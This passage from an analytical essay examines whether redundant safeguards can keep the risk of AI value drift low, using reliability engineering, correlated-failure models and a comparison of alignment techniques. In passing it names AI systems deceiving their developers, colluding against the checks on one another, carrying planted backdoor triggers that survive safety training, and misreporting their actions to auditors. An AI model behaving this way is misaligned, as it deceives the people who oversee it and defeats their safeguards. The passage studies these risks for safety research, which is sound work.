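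Fallenstein's objection seems right but limited. The proposal shows that a system can take real risks along the way and still have a high chance of lasting forever, contrary to the impression the billion-step sum can give. But somebody would have to define the quality measure and show that it doesn't fall on average, and an error in either step would remove the guarantee.

### Three copies over a thousand years

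Redundancy can make the risk per step very small, but the risk still adds up over time. If three copies vote and reset every night, and each has an independent 10^-4 chance of drifting per day, the chance that a majority drifts on a given day is about 3 × 10^-8. The total risk is about 1.1% over 1,000 years, and failure is practically certain over a million years.

More copies change the picture considerably:

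| Copies | Risk over 1,000 years | Over 1 million years | Over 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1% | 99.998% | practically 100% |
| 5 | 0.0004% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 7 | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Any fixed number of copies will eventually fail, but an institution could satisfy the finite-sum condition by starting with three copies and adding two more after a thousand years, two more after a million, two more after a billion, and so on. Each added pair cuts the daily risk by a factor of more than 2,000, while each period is only a thousand times longer than the last, so the total risk would stay below 2% forever.

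So the accumulation argument does not refute the case for redundancy if the copies drift independently. If instead a shared cause made all the copies drift together once in a million days on average, the risk over 1,000 years would be about 31%, however many copies the institution ran.

### Failure rates in long AI tasks

Nobody has measured the chance of value drift over a million steps, let alone a billion. The closest data are on whether AI agents finish long tasks. Failing a task doesn't mean an agent's values have drifted, since an agent that can't fix a bug may still have the same goal. But the data can still help show whether the chance of failure per step stays constant in real AI systems.

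Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested agents on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and recorded how long each task takes a human. Agents succeeded less often on tasks that take humans longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task, fits the results about as well as the curve Kwa and colleagues used. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent's half-life is one hour, it succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. One possible explanation is that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

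A constant failure rate never fit the data perfectly. It implies that an agent can reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as those where it reaches 50%, but Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks had to be a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. For every model, the fitted failure rate fell as the task went on.

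Even if a system's failure rate keeps falling, its chance of survival can still go to zero. In Hamilton's curve, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes over time. For AI agents, k was typically about 0.6. An agent with that value that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at about 6% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 0.1% under a constant rate. But the failure rate falls too slowly to meet the finite-sum condition, so (t/s)^k grows without limit and the chance of survival goes to zero.

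It is also unclear whether the failure rate within a task falls at all. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. In the first hour, the agent fails at 50% of the tasks. Nine tenths of the remaining tasks are easy, so in the second hour it fails at only 18% of them. The overall rate drops even though the rate within each task stays constant. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the kind fitted to Kwa and colleagues' METR data can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

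Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to get around this. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the rate rises during a task, the two-hour run should succeed less often than that. No model's results clearly showed a falling rate. In an older release of the data, all five of the strongest models showed signs of a rising rate when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the newer release, only five models allowed this comparison, and three of them showed such signs. When Zhao kept only tasks timed by human attempts and compared all runs, none of the ten strongest models in that release showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues, which can't be confirmed from the data. Long tasks may simply be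 harder for AI agents than the human times suggest.

Other experiments have found failures accumulating faster than a constant failure rate predicts, but not consistently. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded at about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. Averaged over all ten models, though, success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, a smaller drop than a constant rate would give. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a failure rate that accelerates during long runs.

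*Beyond pass@1* attributes the steeper declines to errors that persist, because an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it. This explanation requires that the first error leave some chance of success, since otherwise later errors could not reduce it. Evidence from a coding agent built on GPT-4 fits this account. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Go
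 drift may behave similarly, since Menon and colleagues found that some trading agents drifted after reading the record of an agent that had already drifted. If so, an operator who measured the drift rate only in fresh copies would underestimate the risk in copies that had been running for months.

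## The case that shared causes keep the risk high

Extra copies of an AI system don't protect against a cause that makes all of them drift together, so such causes have to be very rare for the risk to stay low. The copies that vote and reset every night each have a 10^-4 chance of drifting per day. If one drift in twenty has a shared cause, the chance that such a cause strikes within a thousand years is about 84%. To keep that chance below 1%, the operator would have to keep shared causes to fewer than about one drift in 3,600.

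People who raise this objection accept that the probabilities of independent failures can be multiplied. But they argue that when each failure is already unlikely, nearly all the remaining risk comes from causes that make several failures happen together. Even weak dependence between failures can then affect the risk more than the number of safeguards does.

### Correlation between two safeguards

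The correlation ρ between two failures is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. To see how it affects the joint failure probability, let X be 1 if the first safeguard fails and 0 if it works, and let Y do the same for the second. Each safeguard fails with probability p. The product XY is 1 only when both fail, so the joint failure probability is the average of XY. That average equals the average of X times the average of Y, which is p², plus the covariance of X and Y. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, which are both √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

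P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two safeguards each fail with probability p = 0.01 and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the probability that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, about eleven times the figure for independent failures. If one safeguard fails, the probability that the other also fails is 0.109 instead of 0.01.

The gap widens as the safeguards improve:

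| Failure probability of each safeguard | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if ρ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 | 1,001 |

The p² term shrinks a hundredfold whenever p shrinks tenfold, but the term with ρ shrinks only about tenfold. Once ρ is larger than about p, dependence contributes more to the joint probability than coincidence does. An operator who wants to multiply the two probabilities therefore has to show that the correlation is small even compared with p. For two safeguards with p = 0.001, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint probability from one in a million to two in a million, and noticing the difference would take millions of trials.

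### The beta factor

Engineers who design nuclear safety systems often use more than two redundant parts, and they need a simple way to allow for common causes. Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, proposed what engineers now call the beta-factor model. In this model, some of a component's failures affect that component alone, and the rest come from a common cause that also disables all its redundant partners. The beta factor, β, is the share of failures that have a common cause.

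If a component has a total failure probability of p, the common cause strikes with probability βp, and the component fails by itself with probability (1 − β)p. All n channels fail if the common cause strikes or if they all happen to fail separately. When the probabilities are small, the two routes roughly add up:

P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

With three channels, p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10^-5 and the second is less than 10^-9. The joint failure probability is therefore about 5 × 10^-5, which is 50,000 times the 10^-9 it would be if the channels failed independently.

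The second channel cuts the risk from 0.001 to about 0.000051. The third lowers it by less than 2%, and a fourth by less than 0.002%. However many channels of the same kind the engineers add, the risk is lower than a single channel's by a factor of at most 1/β, which is twenty in this example. The remaining risk can still be small. If a single channel fails once in a billion years, even a β of 0.4 leaves a very safe system, but its safety comes mainly from the quality of each channel.

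Common causes can also account for most of the risk in real calculations. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, estimated the failure probability of a nuclear protection system. His estimate was orders of magnitude higher when he included common-mode failures than when he counted only chance failures.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a 1981 report by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, which had some data for beta values between 0.07 and 0.4. At those values, redundancy can reduce the risk by a factor of about 2.5 to 14. The 1981 report also considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in a thousand demands. Each component could have a failure probability of 0.018 if the components failed independently, but it would need to be below 0.005 with a realistic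 allowance for common causes. Littlewood described such data as scanty. They also come from hardware, and nobody has measured a beta factor for value drift.

Beta may also change when the components improve. Littlewood suggested that the methods engineers use to improve reliability might remove common faults as well as individual ones. But common faults may be of a different kind and harder to find, and Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. Suppose the engineers in the three-channel example make each channel's individual failures ten times rarer but leave the common cause untouched. Each channel now fails with probability 0.000145 instead of 0.001, and beta has risen from 0.05 to 0.34. The chance that all three fail is still 0.00005. Anyone who still assumed a beta of 0.05 would underestimate that risk by a factor of about seven.

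The model is crude for large groups, because a common cause may disable only some of the channels. US nuclear risk assessments now mostly use more detailed models that allow for this. To apply one, analysts must first decide which components are likely to fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises them to look for similarities in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. It also warns that the uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

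The forty copies at the pension fund would belong together on all four counts, because they do the same job, come from the same developer, get the same retraining and read the same market news.

### A common cause for ten safeguards

Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, have a joint failure probability of 10^-10 if they are independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single flaw, perhaps in the training data, disables all ten. If the safeguards otherwise fail independently, the probability that they all fail is

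0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1^10,

which is just above 1%. That is a hundred million times the original figure. Practically all of it comes from the flaw. The operator could switch off seven of the ten safeguards, and the risk would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%.

Adding a safeguard that the flaw doesn't affect, and that independently fails with probability 0.1, would reduce the total risk to about 0.1%. Halving the chance of the flaw would halve the total risk, but no number of extra safeguards with the same weakness could do so. To defend the figure of 10^-10, the operator would need evidence that the chance of any such flaw is no more than about 10^-10.

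### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A common cause can be a difficulty that every system faces, as well as a single event such as a fire or a corrupted dataset. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. Even if the teams never speak to one another, they all have to solve the same problem, and parts of it are harder than others. Littlewood gives the example of an aircraft whose computers carry out the pilot's commands. Any team would find it harder to program a correct response to a landing in severe wind shear than to level flight in perfect conditions.

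For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that such teams might write that would fail on x. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is p, the failure probability of a program chosen at random. Two programs chosen separately both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ),

because the variance of θ is the average of its square minus the square of its average.

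A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Otherwise, the probability that both programs fail together is, on average, higher than the product of their failure probabilities. Eckhardt and Lee thus showed that independent development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the others. A single program fails with probability 0.005, so multiplying gives a probability of 0.000025 that two programs both fail. But two programs both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, so the actual probability is 0.0025, a hundred times as high. The correlation in the earlier formula is about 0.5.

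Hughes reached a similar result for hardware in 1987. Littlewood explains it with an emergency cooling system that has two pumps of the same type and needs only one to start. If the first pump doesn't start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail too. The second pump's chance of failing rises from p to p + Var(θ)/p, where θ now stands for the failure probability in a given set of conditions. This happens even if the first pump doesn't damage the second and the two share no parts.

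Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether adding more programs always makes a voting system safer. A made-up example shows that it may not. Suppose each program fails with probability 0.1 on 10% of inputs, with probability 0.6 on another 1%, and never on the rest. A single program's overall probability of failure is then 0.016.

| Programs voting | Majority fails, by Eckhardt and Lee's model | Majority fails, if independent |
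|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.00928 | 0.00076 |
| 5 | 0.00768 | 0.00004 |
| 7 | 0.00737 | 0.000002 |
| 9 | 0.00742 | 0.0000001 |

Voting removes most of the errors on the moderately hard inputs. On the hardest 1%, most programs are wrong, so a larger vote makes a wrong answer more likely. The risk is lowest with seven programs and then rises towards 1%, while the risk calculated by assuming independent failures keeps falling.

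The same reasoning applies to copies of one AI model. If identical copies receive the same input and always respond the same way, θ is either 0 or 1 for every input, and the copies give no protection. Copies that have read different things, or whose answers involve some randomness, will give some protection.

This model shows the direction of the error but not its size. It describes the average over all systems that might result from choosing programs at random, and any particular pair may share many faults or none. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies in practice, so they tried different assumptions. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture the dependence among several programs, since the chance of identical errors probably changes from input to input. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes their model as essentially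 conceptual, because the variance it depends on is hard to estimate.

### Deliberate diversity

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to programs whose authors are free to work as they like. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. The hope is that inputs that are hard for one method will be easy for the other. Write θA(x) and θB(x) for the proportions of programs that fail on x under methods A and B, and pA and pB for their averages. Then

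P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance can also be negative, which means the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for method A, and programs written with A fail on half of them, while programs written with method B fail on one in a thousand. On another 1% of inputs these rates are reversed, and neither method's programs fail on the rest. Each program then fails with probability 0.005, so independent failures would coincide with probability 0.000025. The actual joint failure probability is 0.00001, less than half of that. Two programs written with the same method would fail together with probability 0.0025.

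Diversity can help even if the covariance is positive. The joint failure probability is the average of θA × θB for a mixed pair, of θA² for two As, and of θB² for two Bs. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, the first average is at most the mean of the other two. If an engineer has no reason to think that two As are safer than two Bs, or the reverse, a mixed pair is the best choice. With five programs and three methods, two As, two Bs and a C are better than three As, a B and a C.

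This rule holds for systems that fail only when every program fails. For systems that work only if at least two of their three programs work, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule whose conditions anyone could check in practice. An operator whose AI copies decide by majority vote therefore can't assume that mixing methods is always best.

Littlewood later extended the model to hardware and worked through invented data for a system with two types of component, A and B. His estimate of the joint failure probability was 0.091 for two As, 0.076 for two Bs and 0.066 for one of each. The mixed pair was the safest, but its risk was still more than twice the 0.029 he got by assuming independence. He thought negatively correlated failures might be very rare in practice.

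A less reliable safeguard can add more protection than a second copy of a reliable one if its failures are independent of the first's. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability 0.001, and a second of the same type, with the same overall failure rate, fails 5% of the time when the first has failed. A different safeguard with independent failures would be the better addition as long as it fails less than 5% of the time. A monitor that misses 4% of cases would therefore protect the system better than the second copy, but one that misses 10% would not. The operator would also have to establish that the monitor's failures really were independent.

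### Seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for giving AI systems the right goals, to find out which would fail in the same conditions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI does the rating according to written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable system, in the hope that the system will learn more than the supervisor could teach it.

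The other four work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results. Scientist AI is a proposal to build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

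Dung and Mai compared these techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- **Cost:** developers won't pay the price of the technique, in money or lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** systems learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against the developers instead.
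- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in many other areas.
- **Judging:** checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a system that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

Their verdicts were as follows, where "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
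|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

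RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have nearly the same weaknesses. All three are easy to add to the way companies already train models, and all three depend on accurate feedback from people or models. Adding the other two to RLHF protects a developer against the conditions to which RLHF is vulnerable only to the extent that one technique might happen to work where another fails.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate is meant to expose deception, which representation engineering may miss. Representation engineering doesn't depend on several AIs staying honest with one another, or on people being able to judge difficult work. According to the table, only dangerous generalisation threatens both. Dangerous generalisation is the condition closest to value drift, and every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to it.

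These verdicts rest on the authors' judgment, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". For example, they reasoned that RLHF breaks down at very high capability because people can't tell whether statements far beyond their own knowledge are true. That is plausible, but they didn't run the techniques side by side to count how often the techniques failed together. Their discussion also differs from the table in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table has "no" for both, and at one point they describe deception as the only weakness of representation engineering.

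Even if every verdict in the table is right, the table doesn't show how correlated the failures are. A "yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing in that condition. Suppose there is a 20% chance that deception emerges early, and that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation work perfectly otherwise. If each has an independent 90% chance of failing when deception does emerge, the chance that all three fail is about 15%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.02%. The table would show "yes" for all three techniques in both cases.

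Some experimental evidence suggests that standard techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that made language models behave badly. RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training together didn't always remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that one flaw can survive several safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often such flaws arise on their own, because the researchers planted this one.

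Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest. But developers may not be able to combine the techniques that differ most. Representation engineering fits easily into current training, but nobody has shown that debate works as part of a highly capable general system. Scientist AI would need a new training method and would probably be less capable for some time, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

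The analysis also covers only techniques that try to make a system safe through its training and design. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety evaluations and outside governance, which they consider promising additions because these methods work so differently. The pension fund's human audit is one such safeguard. It could catch drift that every training technique had missed, provided that the auditors check the actual trades and don't rely on the AI system's report of what it bought.

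## The case that a tiny product says little about the real risk

Suppose the pension fund's developer has allowed for every common cause it can think of and still calculates a risk of 10^-10. The calculation may be wrong, and for very small estimates that possibility can matter far more than the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound.

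Write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X given A). Readers have to estimate the chance of argument failure, P(not A), and the risk if the argument fails, P(X given not A). Suppose the developer's argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%. The total is

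10^-10 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

which is ten million times the developer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the developer added ten more safeguards and calculated 10^-20, the total would still be about 0.001, unless the new safeguards also helped in the case where the reasoning is wrong.

If the failures of Dung and Mai's ten safeguards are perfectly correlated rather than independent, the risk is 10%. If the dependence is milder, and each later safeguard fails half the time once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is only about 0.0002. But even a 1% chance of this milder dependence adds about 2 × 10^-6 to the risk, which is 20,000 times the original estimate of 10^-10.

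The argument can fail if the developer overlooks a common cause, measures the individual failure rates badly, or defines drift so narrowly that the calculation leaves out the dangerous kind.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three groups. The theory behind a calculation may be inadequate, the model may apply a good theory badly, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. The chance that the argument is sound is then

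P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculation correct),

if mistakes in the calculation don't depend on the other two.

History has examples of each kind of error. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

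Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at other fields:

- Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases.
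- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

They treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since journals don't retract papers whose flaws nobody notices. They infer from the hospital figures that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation is not unreasonable, because risk analysts probably make fewer mistakes than busy hospital staff, but not many orders of magnitude fewer.

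These rates are a poor guide to the exact chance that a given safety argument fails. A rounding error seldom changes a paper's conclusion, and a wrong dose is a different kind of mistake from a wrong theory. But the error rates are millions of times larger than 10^-10, so the developer could ignore argument failure only if those rates were wildly unrepresentative. The developer also relies on a theory of how training and experience change an AI system's goals, and that theory is much less settled than the physics behind Castle Bravo.

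### The collider case

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into more strangelets. Dar and colleagues answered in 1999 with an argument from cosmic rays, which have been colliding in space for billions of years at similar or higher energies. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and destroy them. The physicists used the rate at which stars explode to put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year of operation.

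The argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that if each step had a 10^-4 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Even if an error left only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the possibility of error would add 3 × 10^-9 to the risk, which is more than the published bound.

The safety case did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even in a universe where planets are often destroyed, observers will always find themselves on one that has survived. They corrected for this and, using another analysis as well, put the risk below 10^-12 per year. Experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument, but fixing it revealed no danger and even produced a tighter bound on the risk. An unsound argument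 can have a true conclusion, and P(X given not A) may be small for that reason.

The next dispute was over whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano concluded in 2008 that there was no significant risk, without giving a probability. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. It is hard to see how a chain of human reasoning could justify that much confidence.

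Ord and colleagues worked out what the collider's defenders would need to show. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. A disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, so its probability must be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. If the safety argument had a 10^-4 chance of failing, the probability of disaster given that it failed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a probability without further argument, although they stressed that the numbers were only illustrative.

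They also praised Giddings and Mangano's case for having three layers, all of which must fail for the Earth to be in danger. Black holes this small should evaporate at once. If they don't, theory suggests they would keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones here. If they are both stable and neutral, dense stars would have trapped those made by cosmic rays, and the stars would not have lasted as long as they have.

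Combining safety arguments has the same weakness as combining safeguards, because they may fail together. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing and are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. If the second fails half the time when the first does, that probability is 0.005. A developer who writes two safety cases from the same test results has probably gained little from the second, while an outside team that starts from different data and theories could add much more.

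### Does this make every risk look large?

Doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate of 50% as easily as raise it. But an estimate of 10^-10 has almost no room to fall, and nearly any figure that could replace it is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 1, so somebody who claims that catastrophe is 99.9999999% certain also has to allow for the chance that their argument is wrong.

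A more worrying objection is that the formula could rule out every action, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the related worry that a large enough imagined disaster would justify any precaution, and dismisses it for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The pencil reply does not carry over to value drift, because there are known ways for an AI system's goals to change and no equally plausible way for guarding against drift to cause the same harm.

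Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be flawed. In their main example, they raise a risk estimate from the reported 10^-9 to 10^-6. If there is a 90% chance that their argument is flawed, and readers should in that case take safety reports at face value, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 10^-7, which is still about a hundred times the reported figure.

P(X given not A) is the hardest part of the formula to defend, because critics can choose it to get the answer they want. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* objects to arguments that assign a modest probability, such as 1%, to an implausible claim without new evidence and then rely on the huge stakes. If the critic has no reason for the 10% in the fund's case, the resulting 0.001 doesn't measure the risk. But the developer needs evidence too. To defend 10^-10,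 it has to show that P(not A) × P(X given not A) is no larger than about 10^-10. If the argument has a 1% chance of failing, the risk given that failure would have to be no more than about one in a hundred million.

Some small probabilities can be estimated reliably. Ord and colleagues mention that running a lottery requires correct estimates of probabilities below one in a million. Lottery operators can make these estimates because they designed the draw to be random. Estimates of the chance that an AI system's goals survive years of learning have no comparable basis.

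### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky named one common way of reaching a misleadingly small product the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy* recounts his main example, an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which made Trump's overall chance at most 0.5^6, or just under 2%.

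Trump won the nomination, but one surprise doesn't refute a forecast of 2%. The odds the model implied partway through the race are more informative. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. If he still had a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, his chance of winning the nomination was 25%, but prediction markets implied 75%.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found a different inconsistency. Every candidate had to gain attention, survive scrutiny and collect delegates, so the same reasoning would give each of the original 17 about a 2% chance. Those chances add up to less than a third, even though one of them had to win. Peter Bruce noted in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* that the number of stages was also arbitrary. Trump's chance would have been 6% with four stages and 0.8% with seven.

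Yudkowsky identified three errors behind such estimates.

**Using unconditional probabilities.** The chain rule requires the chance of passing each stage given that the candidate has passed all the earlier ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate with an 80% chance at every stage or a weak one with a 20% chance. His chance at any single stage, viewed from the start, is 50%. But his chance of passing all six is

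0.5 × 0.8^6 + 0.5 × 0.2^6 ≈ 0.13,

over eight times Silver's figure. Once he has passed four stages he is almost certainly a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the other two is about 64%. Silver certainly knew about conditional probability. Yudkowsky's point is that people who merely imagine a surprising success don't change their minds nearly as much as they would if they saw it happen.

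People tend to choose middling probabilities and avoid ones near 1, partly because they have heard that experts are overconfident. Someone who won't go above 80% for any stage can never give a ten-stage outcome more than 11%, however likely it is. A sceptic can exploit this by splitting the stages further, which lowers the product.

Multiplying the probabilities of the listed stages gives the probability that the outcome happens by way of all of them. If the outcome can also happen in other ways, its total probability is higher. Trump, for example, won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, so he never had to survive the "Endgame" stage.

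Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way, and called it a "doomed methodology". Silver later thought he should have started from a probability of 10% to 12% (discussed in Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*).

### In defence of stages

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk 2016), Kaufman replied that he had avoided the errors. He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going right, and had said so in a footnote. He had looked for routes other than scanning the brain, and thought that one of them, physically reviving the body, had less than a 0.1% chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles.

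He did concede that it is very hard to imagine a string of surprising successes and fully absorb what they would teach you. He also conceded that an early version of his model had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected this.

Kaufman's best evidence for the method is that businesses use it routinely. To predict how many website visitors will become customers, they estimate the share that gets through each step and multiply. Kaufman says this works far better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can count how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay, which gives it the conditional probability that the chain rule needs. No such counts exist for cryonics or AI catastrophe, so the success of multiplying measured rates gives little support to estimates built from guesses.

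Other defenders point out that the chain rule is a theorem, so having many stages cannot itself be the mistake. They complain that people now cite the fallacy by name to dismiss any estimate with several steps, without saying which probability is wrong. The complaint is fair, because a useful criticism has to identify a stage that isn't necessary, a probability estimated without considering what the earlier stages would reveal, or a route that the list leaves out.

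The defenders disagree about which error matters most. One view is that critics make too much of missing routes, because the listed stages in many forecasts are necessary or nearly so. On this view, critics also pay too little attention to the correlation between stages. A forecaster who turns out to be wrong about the first three stages probably has a mistaken picture of the world and should distrust it when estimating the fourth. The same seems true of safeguards, since if nine have failed, people's reasons for trusting the tenth are probably mistaken too. Neither this argument nor two examples chosen by a critic can prove that staged estimates are generally too low.

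### The same arithmetic on both sides

People have used staged products to argue that AI catastrophe is unlikely. Joe Carlsmith, in a report on power-seeking AI, split the danger into six premises and arrived at about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compared his numbers with those of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events:

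| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, strategically aware AI agents are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning them is difficult | 40% | 58% |
| Some cause high-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
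| Product of the column | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

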